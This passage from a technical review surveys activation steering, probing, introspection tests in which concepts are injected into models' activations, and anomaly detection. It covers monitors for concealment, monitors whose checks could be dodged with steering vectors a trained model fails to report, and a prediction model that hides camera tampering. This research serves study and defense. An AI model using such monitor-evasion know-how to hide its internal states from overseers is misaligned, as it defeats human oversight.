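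The growth of the stream with depth explains much of the pattern in the probe scores. The average score rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27. Divided by the stream's length, it was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24, so the relative signal stopped growing around the middle of the model. The stream's growth can't explain the steering results, because layers 16 and 24 had the same relative signal and received the same relative push, yet steering at one layer produced 6 owls and at the other 225.

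The two measurements still differ in that the probe read the last token of the prompt, while steering changed every token of the answer. Vo and colleagues also measured the stream's length at that prompt token, so the scaling could be somewhat off for the tokens they steered. The sweep shows where someone can insert the trait, which may not be where the fine-tuned models represent it.

The result is also specific to this direction. The owl–dolphin direction, at half the strength, produced owls in 10 to 21% of answers at layers 17 to 20. Vo and colleagues also point out that other researchers have steered character traits in the same Qwen model at layers 16 and 20.

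### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layer for reading emotion with the best layer for steering it, in three models that take text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions, then steered each layer by adding emotion directions scaled to 12% of the length of the residual stream vector. A separate classifier scored the emotion of the resulting text. They number layers from 0.

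| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27, the last layer, raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same amount as a random vector. This small effect is expected, because a change there can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model samples.

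The study's headline 26-fold gap is between steering four layers together, which raised the probability by 0.55, and steering layer 27 alone. It therefore reflects the number of layers as well as their depth. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect of steering layer 27. Switching from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, and steering three more layers added another 0.40.

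Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer always falls at roughly 50 to 75% depth, but the evidence is thin. In MiniCPM, steering four layers together raised joy by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so its "best" layer may be mostly due to chance. The conclusion then rests on two models, with peaks at 48% and 74%. Vo and colleagues found a peak outside this band, at 93%, in a model from the same Qwen2.5 family. The difference may be due to the behaviours being steered. Steering at a late layer can be enough to make a model write one particular word, whereas a joyful tone has to build up over many words.

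The gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering can also matter less than it seems, when many layers give nearly the same probe accuracy. In the Qwen model, the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise reports that probe scores vary little from three-eighths of the depth upwards. At the layer its experiments used, the AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept.

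The score $d'$ is a better guide than probe accuracy to which layer to steer. It measures how far apart two classes of activations lie relative to their spread. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by $d'$ and then steered three models on multiple-choice questions. Steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and the best of the top three achieved 97%. This took 15 steered runs instead of 110. The advantage of $d'$ may be that it keeps growing as the classes move further apart, while probe accuracy stops rising once they barely overlap. The method did worst on hallucination in all three models.

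A designer can use a reading score to shortlist a few layers, but has to steer at each of them before claiming that the direction matters there.

### Steering the answer instead of the state before it

A steering test can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) studied whether video models represent that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. In the steering experiments, the models could choose a letter that stood for an answer or one that meant "not enough evidence yet".

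Suppose that letter is always C. Near the output, activations from videos with and without the evidence differ partly because the model is about to write C in only one of the two cases. A direction built from this difference includes a push away from C. Adding it makes the model stop writing C even if the model never used any internal judgement about the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what led to the original answer.

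Ben-Ami and colleagues guard against this with an eligibility rule. They train a second probe at each layer to predict the letter the model will choose, and they do not steer at layers where that probe works well. In their models, at every layer where the evidence probe scored above about 0.72, the second probe predicted the answer letter with an AUROC of at least 0.90. They therefore had to steer near the middle of the model, below the layers where the evidence was easiest to read.

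The effect persisted in both models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the evidence direction turned 101 refusals into answers, while an equally large change taken from a different example turned only 3. In InternVL3.5-8B, the counts were 91 and 7. The proportions of the answer letters stayed about the same, as we would expect if steering changed whether the model answered but not what it answered. Shuffling the order of the options made the mid-depth effect stronger.

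In an earlier measurement, Ben-Ami and colleagues used a control that matched only the number of components they changed. When they switched to a stricter control that matched the size of the change for each example, the effect shrank by about a third. Subtracting the direction didn't work as a test of necessity, because it changed the models no more specifically than an equally large change in a wrong direction did. So the state they found can make a model commit to an answer, but the model may not need that state to do so.

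By this rule, the owl result is ambiguous. Steering with the teacher direction worked only from 75% depth onward, where the model may already be choosing which animal to name, and Vo and colleagues report no probe for that choice. Steering at those layers might reproduce the preference, or only make the word "owl" more likely.

Wang and colleagues' best steering layers for Qwen look safer, because the emotion word didn't appear among the logit lens's top 50 candidates until layer 23. But the logit lens often misses an answer that is already present, as it did with the medical model in the section on lenses. A probe trained to detect the coming answer is a stricter check.

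### Avoiding a word and saying it

The same concept can serve different functions at different depths. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. For this example, they asked Claude to name either the implied country or a different one. They took 63 such items that Claude handled well in both versions and removed the Jacobian lens direction for the implied word at one of two depths.

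| Layers where they removed the direction | When asked to name the concept | When asked to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38–54% depth | almost no change | about five times as many failures |
| 75–92% depth | less likely to say it | even less likely to say it |

In the upper layers, the direction for "France" promotes that word in the output, so removing the direction makes the word less likely whatever the question. In the lower band, the model seems to need the direction to identify which word to avoid. When told not to say "France", it says the word more often if the direction has been removed. Removing the direction for another country caused a much smaller increase in these failures, so general damage explains only part of the effect.

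A test of a monitor for concealment has to include a task that requires the model to withhold the concept. If a designer removes the concept's direction at 45% depth, only asks the model to name the concept, and finds no change, they might conclude that the model doesn't use the direction there. That would be wrong, because the model does use it when withholding the concept.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped an unspoken intermediate concept in the model's reasoning, the swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the final answer did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Steering an intermediate concept after the layers that use it will probably do little, even if a probe can still read the concept there.

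### How later layers undo a change

A steering change made at an early layer passes through many later layers, and some of them counteract it. Researchers call this self-repair. They first found it when they removed parts of a model and the output changed less than those parts' contributions would suggest.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts early work on self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled one. In a small task where a model completes a sentence with the right person's name, disabling the attention heads that supply the name activates backup heads. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP blocks that lower the score of the leading token. These blocks lower the score less if an earlier change has already reduced it. In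 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to a few neurons that behave in this way, and part to normalization.

A small example shows how normalization contributes to the recovery. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), where the first number is the support for the right answer and two attention heads contribute 3 each to that number. The stream's length is 10, so scaling it to length 1 turns the 6 into 0.60. If we remove one head, the stream becomes (3, 8), with a length of about 8.5, and scaling turns the 3 into 0.35. Without the change in length, the support would have halved to 0.30. Normalization therefore recovers about a sixth of the loss without any other component reacting.

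More recent work suggests that components normally oppose one another, not only after a disruption. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those in its favour. Compensation also seems to depend on the content of what is removed rather than the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found this in an image model by comparing the removal of a block with random changes of the same size.

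Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked at what layers do to an altered activation in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took an activation $x$ from ordinary text and turned it by an angle $\theta$ towards a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1, keeping its length the same:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right)$$

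Then they passed the result through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as $\theta$ changed. The output moved slowly close to a natural activation, so the layers shrank small changes there. Between two natural activations, there was usually a zone where the output moved fast. Finlayson and colleagues describe the space as a cluster of basins, in which an activation tends to slide back after a small push but ends up in another basin if it is pushed over the edge.

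Researchers found one basin for refusing and one for complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If steering works like this in general, its effect should have a threshold, and a test at one modest strength could easily stay below it. In some experiments, the researchers removed all earlier text except a start marker, which isolates the MLP blocks but leaves out most of what attention normally does.

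*Stories in Space* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the effect of steering can fade in later layers. It steered along probe weights for properties such as happiness, at an early layer where its probes worked about as well as at any other. The model's behaviour didn't change. Probes detected the steering at the layer where it was applied, but not a few layers later. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, but it's also possible that later layers didn't use the direction and their larger updates outweighed it.

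Both explanations could apply to the owl steering at layer 16. Vo and colleagues measured only the text, so we can't tell whether the later layers erased the steering's effect or whether it reached the final layer without making the model write "owl".

### When the output stays the same

An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the model. The later layers may have corrected the change, or it may still be present but irrelevant to the question used in the test. For example, the early removal of "France" looked harmless until the model had to avoid the word. Similarly, without the system prompt, the tenth-generation owl models gave answers that looked like those of a model never trained on owls.

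A designer can distinguish these cases by running the model on the same text with and without steering and comparing the probe's scores at every layer above the steered one. If the difference vanishes within a few layers, the model has corrected or overwritten the change, and steering several layers at once is worth trying. If the difference lasts to the top layer but the behaviour doesn't change, the model probably doesn't use that direction for this task. The comparison also shows how many layers above a change a monitor can still detect it.

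Layer numbers need some care in this comparison. Ben-Ami and colleagues found that when their software changed the stream at a given layer, that layer's recorded activation stayed exactly the same in all 120 measurements, and the change first appeared in the record one layer later. Someone who checks only the steered layer could wrongly conclude that the steering had failed.

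## Which changes to its own activations a model can report

Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one shows how many layers a change persists through, but it requires access to the activations and a second run. Asking the model whether anything has changed requires neither. However, a model can write a convincing description of its internal state that doesn't depend on that state. Researchers therefore test these reports by making a known change to the activations and asking the model about it.

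### The injection test

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the usual form of this test, using Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. For each of 50 words, Lindsey built a concept vector with the "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues also used later. The test adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

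The yes-or-no part is more informative. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may well write "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, without having recognised anything unusual. The vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes".

Another Claude model graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported detecting an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and named it correctly. Requiring the report to come first excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own strange output.

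Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, split the score into four rates:

| Rate | Trials | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | with an injection | the model claims to detect one |
| False alarms | without an injection | the model claims to detect one |
| Success | with an injection | the model claims to detect one and names the concept |
| Forced naming | with an injection, and an answer that already begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought" | the model names the concept |

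A detection rate is meaningless without the false-alarm rate. The base version of Google's Gemma3-27B, which has had no chat training, reports detecting an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers carry no information about the injection.

### Claude's best layer

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but this is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and a deployed monitor would need a much lower rate.

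The success rate peaked sharply when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the model. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting anything unusual, or reported something unusual only after mentioning the concept. In one answer, it denied detecting a thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes.

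The location of the peak is hard to interpret because Lindsey computed each vector at the same layer where he injected it. Layers around two thirds of the way through the model may produce the cleanest concept vectors, or the layers above them may be best at recognising a change. Computing the vectors at one layer and injecting them at others, after correcting for differences in format between layers, would help distinguish these explanations.

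The best layer also depends on what the model has to report. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intended if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector into its activations on the text before the word. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for reporting injected thoughts.

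The reports depended heavily on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Developers should expect a model to report a change far less than 20% of the time if it isn't told what to look for.

### Detecting and naming at different depths

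Macar and colleagues repeated the test with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. The detection rate was highest for injections at middle layers, while the forced-naming rate kept rising as injections moved towards the late layers. This makes sense if a vector injected late can push the model directly towards a word, whereas detection requires further processing after the injection. The overall success rate was highest at layer 37, or 60% depth.

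To find where this processing happens, the researchers injected vectors at layer 37 and replaced the output of each later MLP block, one at a time, with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 block had the largest effect, reducing detection by more than a third, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when the researchers copied its output from an injected run into a normal one.

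They then broke the MLP blocks down into features, using a separately trained approximation of each block. Some features in layers 45 to 61, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. A very large number of weaker features, concentrated in the layers just above the injection, respond to particular kinds of change and suppress the gates. The model can report an injection once enough of these weaker features have suppressed the gates.

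Resetting the top gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced naming, where the researchers start the answer for the model, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So in many cases the model could still name the concept, even though without that start it would have denied detecting anything.

The gates are much weaker in the base model, which fits its failure on the test. Lindsey also found that no base version of Claude had a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Macar and colleagues tested a copy of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of training. The base model and the copy trained to imitate good answers both had high false-alarm rates. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After that stage, the model gave almost no false alarms and still detected some real changes.

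Chat training also seems to make models report less. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that is always added to one MLP block's output, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. A low report rate may therefore reflect a model's habit of denying that it has internal states, as well as a lack of information about them.

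### Heads that relay the change to the answer

If researchers inject a vector only into the question, attention heads have to carry its effects to the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that are particularly good at relaying the Jacobian lens's word directions. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers by their weights alone, requiring each head to amplify these directions and keep different words distinct. Most of the selected heads are in the lower half of Claude's middle layers, roughly 38% to 65% of the way through the model.

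Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. The model otherwise worked almost normally. Its top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% with the random heads off.

This test measures whether the model can name an injected concept rather than whether it can detect one, because the answer already contained a claim to have detected a thought. The result also depends on the part of the activation that the lens can express. When Gurnee and colleagues injected only that part of a concept vector, the model reported the concept nearly as often as when they injected the lens direction itself. Injecting the rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

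Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers, one at a time, barely affected detection in Gemma. The two results are compatible. Attention has less to relay if the vector is also present at the answer's tokens, as in Lindsey's version, and other layers may compensate for the one removed.

Attention heads matter for detection when the model must also report where the change occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of the tokens or at none, and the model must answer with the token's label or "none".

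| Model | Finds the altered token | Answers "none" when nothing changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are for concepts that had worked best in an earlier round, so they somewhat overstate the models' ability. With random vectors of the same length, the models identified the altered token less often than they would have by guessing.

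Zou and colleagues identified a group of 32 heads in the middle layers that influences whether the model reports a position at all. One or two heads in a slightly higher layer, between about 53% and 67% depth, help determine which position it reports. When the researchers gave the two groups outputs from injections at different tokens, the model named the injected token for the higher heads in 38 to 40% of trials and the one for the middle-layer heads in only 3 to 5%.

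### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection may also make "yes" more likely as the answer to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. They injected a concept vector into a sentence, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and subtracted its score for "NO" from its score for "YES". They counted any rise in this difference above the model's normal value as a detection.

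By this measure, injections at layer 0 gave an accuracy of up to 97.3%. But the same injections moved the scores by almost exactly the same amount when the researchers asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

| Injected layer | Shift towards "YES", detection question | Shift towards "YES", factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
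| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so detection is not needed to explain them. The 97.3% is also misleading about the model's answers. The model's normal score difference was −3.96, and the strongest injection at layer 0 added 3.19, so on average the model still preferred "NO".

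A shift towards answering "yes" does not explain every positive result. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. That shouldn't happen if detection depends only on how far a vector points towards "yes", because reversing the vector would then push towards "no".

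However, easy factual questions may be too weak a control. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated Lindsey's test on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little general shift towards "yes". But when they asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into another model, at many layers it answered yes as often as when asked about itself. Even at layer 30, one of the better layers, a strong injection made Qwen claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect a thought injected into itself more often than that, so some of the effect remains after this control. A good test of self-reports therefore needs control questions as strange as the one about injected thoughts, as well as ones with obvious answers.

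### Finding the altered sentence

In their main experiment, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and compared the model's scores for the ten numbers. A general shift towards "yes" can't help the model choose among the sentences. They altered each sentence in turn, so a preference for a particular number or sentence could not raise the average either.

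| Injected layer | Strength | Correct sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 11 to 20 | all tested | about 10% or less |

Guessing gives 10%. The model could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy at layer 3, compared with 50% for guessing. This ability was also limited to injections at early layers, and accuracy averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30.

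To explain the pattern, the researchers injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and traced its effects through later layers. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the altered sentence. By the top third of the layers, the share of heads doing so had fallen to 37%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Meanwhile, the share of trials in which the logit lens gave the right sentence rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

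The difference between runs with and without the injection, measured along the injected vector, shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer. The two streams also moved back towards the same direction, with the cosine of the angle between them returning towards 1. The researchers conclude that an early injection leaves the model enough layers to work out an answer before the signal disappears, while a late one does not.

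The measurements show less fading than this account requires. Even if the injected vector didn't change, the cosine between the stream with it and the stream without it would approach 1 as the stream's length grew, because the same vector changes the direction of a longer stream less. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream gives a cosine of 0.45 when the stream's length is 2.5, and 0.97 when it is 20.

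The shrinking component along the original vector is better evidence, but the information may have moved into other directions, which a probe can test. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara trained linear probes to separate normal runs from runs altered at layer 16 in two 7-billion-parameter models. The probes made no errors on 48 held-out examples at layers 20 and 24 of both models, or at layer 31 of the 32-layer Mistral model. A monitor that checks only the original vector could miss a change that a newly trained probe would easily detect.

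### Why the best layer differs between tests

Models report injections best when they are made near the bottom of the model in Hahami and colleagues' tests, and about two thirds of the way up in Lindsey's. One possible reason is that Hahami and colleagues added vectors of the same length at every layer. Activations in the residual stream are longer at higher layers, so a vector of the same length is a relatively smaller change there.

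*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured a typical stream length of 2.46 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Hahami and colleagues got their best result at that layer with a vector of length 5, about twice the typical stream length. They also tried lengths of up to 20, enough to keep that ratio until the stream's length reached about 10.

Rubin and colleagues then tested the explanation directly on the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. They used nine sentences and made every injected vector four times as long as the typical stream vector at its layer. They applied a linear probe to the last token of the prompt at layer 24.

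| Injected layer | Model's answer correct | Probe correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

Random guessing would be 11.1% accurate. The model's accuracy fell by more than half within the first tenth of the layers, even though the size of the change relative to the residual stream stayed the same. Changes of the same relative size may not disturb the model equally, but the growth of the stream can't fully explain the drop.

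Model size doesn't explain the difference well either. OLMo has four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but both did best with very early injections. In the much larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, the detection rate was highest at layer 30, which is 32% depth in Qwen3-235B and 24% in Llama 3.1 405B. Size may still matter for the shift towards "yes". Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, acknowledge that this problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

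The choice of which tokens to inject into seems to affect whether the model names the concept more than whether it detects the injection. Lindsey continued the injection through the answer, whereas Hahami and colleagues injected only into a sentence in the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald compared the two approaches in Qwen by stopping the injection at the end of the user's turn. Detection hardly changed at any layer, but for injections at layer 50 and above, the model mentioned the concept much less often.

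The task itself probably explains most of the difference. To find a sentence, the model has to convert a change at an earlier token into a number at the last one, and attention heads at particular layers do this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zou and colleagues found that the head that matters most for the reported position is at layer 17, so an injection at layer 20 comes too late to affect it. This can't explain why Hahami and colleagues' model already failed at layer 11, though heads at lower layers may also need earlier input.

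Lindsey's score, by contrast, requires the model to name the concept, which favours later injections. In Qwen3-235B, for example, the detection rate peaked at layer 30 of 94, but the rate of detecting and correctly naming the concept peaked at layer 70 (74% depth), not far from Claude's peak. In Llama 3.1 405B, both rates peaked at layer 30. Qwen's layer 70 peak is a little uncertain because the researchers excluded its many incoherent answers to injections around that layer.

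Two thirds of the way up the model is the best injection depth for one kind of report in Claude, so a builder should not assume the same depth applies to other kinds of report or other models.

### A "yes" that the last layers suppress

A model's internal processing may favour "yes" when it is asked about an injected concept, even though it answers "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues showed this in *Latent Introspection* (2026) with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only from its effects on the stored results for the earlier tokens.

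With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone sampling answers would conclude that the model detects nothing. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explains how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and includes the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

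Under the logit lens, the answers in runs with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48, well above the injected layers. The difference was largest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in injected runs. It fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The logit lens is fairly reliable this close to the output.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same drop in the last layers of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Lederman and Mahowald found it in their two larger models. When those larger models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection, and then fell towards the output. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", by contrast, injection lowered the ratio. If the ratio starts out tiny, "no" can still be much more likely than "yes"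 after a large increase.

Gates like those Macar and colleagues found in Gemma would be a natural explanation for the drop in Qwen, since they promote "No" in the upper layers, but nobody has tested whether they cause it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also think the model may default to "no" because the question is so unlike its training data.

The control questions support a real effect but leave some doubt. Injections shifted answers to clear-cut factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But they shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions this shift was larger than the one for the question about injection. Injections may therefore affect any answer the model is unsure of.

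The effect of the prompt is also hard to predict. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave accuracies of 68 to 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection, and the 84% came from adding meaningless filler text. The document that helped Qwen so much reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that reads the model's "yes" at 90 to 97% depth may recover some of the information missing from the answer, but someone would have to check the question's wording separately for each model.

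A probe can find the altered sentence without the model being asked about it. Rubin and colleagues compared their probe with OLMo's own answers at different points in training, always with an injection at layer 0. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small part of the training, the probe found the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe reached 37.2% before training, with random weights, so the information that locates the change is partly a by-product of the architecture. A model that learns to report the change is using a very conspicuous trace, and its success is weak evidence that it could report subtler things about its own processing.

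### Detecting a change without knowing its content

When models do report an injection, they often get the concept wrong. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. In 4,733 answers, the model reported detecting an injection but named the wrong concept, and in 75% of these it named "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no apparent relation to the injected concepts.

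Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that a correct name comes from the vector pushing the model directly towards that word. The timing of the answers is consistent with this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer for every injection layer they compared. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35, as if the vector had to keep pushing for a while before its word became more likely than "apple".

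They also put the injected word in the model's first reply, where it would normally have written "Ok." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. Naming and detection can therefore change separately, as they do in Gemma.

Some results suggest that the model retains information about the injected content, even if it does not use that information to detect the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen-32B to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine after the injection had stopped. They shuffled the list so that making a word more likely would not by itself produce the right number. Reading the answer at layer 62 with their best prompt, they recovered "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows the injection has lasting effects, not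 that the model recognises them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

Even when detection doesn't depend on the concept's meaning, it may depend on the vector's direction. Lindsey found that Claude reported no random vectors until they were as long as concept vectors at four times the usual strength, and then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. But when Rubin and colleagues forced OLMo to pick a sentence, with injections at layer 6, it did nearly as well with random vectors (33%) as with concept vectors (43%). Perhaps a random vector affects a model enough for it to choose between sentences, but not enough to overcome its tendency to answer that nothing happened.

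For monitoring, this means that a model's "yes" is more informative than its explanation, because the explanations often mentioned apples incorrectly.

### Models trained to report injections

Training can make the reports far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts to report whether a vector was present in their activations and what it represented. The vectors were injected at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and the models were tested on 121 new concepts.

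| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models reported a change on unaltered runs. The researchers repeated the training and testing at other depths in two models.

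| Depth of injection | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 44%, but it also reported an injection in every unaltered run | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

These results are nearly the reverse of those for finding a sentence, where only early injections worked. They also show that a model can report an injection at 83% depth, so having few layers left does not in itself prevent a report. Here the injection was already at the last token, so the model did not have to move it there from an earlier sentence.

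Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced how the trained Gemma model produces its reports. Vectors for different concepts start out pointing in different directions at layer 28, and the layers above gradually turn their effects towards a shared direction. The cosine with that direction rises from about 0.2 to 0.75 by layer 41, the last layer. When they skipped the layers in between and added a raw concept vector at layer 41, the probability of a reported detection was 0.33, about the same as for random noise (0.31). When they added the turned version, predicted from the raw vector with a simple linear formula, the probability was 0.50, matching a normal injection at layer 28. This is further evidence that an injected vector can fade along its original direction while its effect remains easy to detect.

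The trained models fail to detect changes that differ too much from their training examples. The training vectors were differences between average activations. When other methods produced vectors for the same concepts, Gemma's detection rate depended on how similar those vectors were to the training vectors. The rate was 91% for vectors from logistic regression (cosine similarity 0.86), but 1% for vectors from principal component analysis (0.29). An attacker who knew this could choose a vector that the model would not report.

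The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less. Although the trained models could report steering, vectors that pushed them towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

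Without such training, a model may fail to report even a state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a direction associated with pain into models. The injected state changed what the models did, and a probe could still detect it where they formed their answers. The models could also learn to name it without error. But when simply asked about it in various ways, they reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

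## Detecting unusual activations without labelled examples

Researchers could train a probe for the pain state because they had injected it and so had examples with and without it. Developers have no such examples for a problem that nobody has seen yet. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, called the trusted set. It records the model's activations on the trusted set and flags any later activation that is too far from the recorded ones.

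Sometimes nobody can label the examples, even after the event. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The footage looks the same either way, so nobody can use it to label the predictions. But the developer may have some cases in which the diamond certainly stayed. If the model's internal computation differs when it predicts tampering, a detector could flag predictions whose activations don't resemble those cases.

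This works only if the trusted set covers ordinary use and the problem changes the activations at the layer being read. Harmless inputs unlike anything in the trusted set cause false alarms, and the method misses problems that leave the activations within their normal range.

### Measuring distance from normal

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, it is

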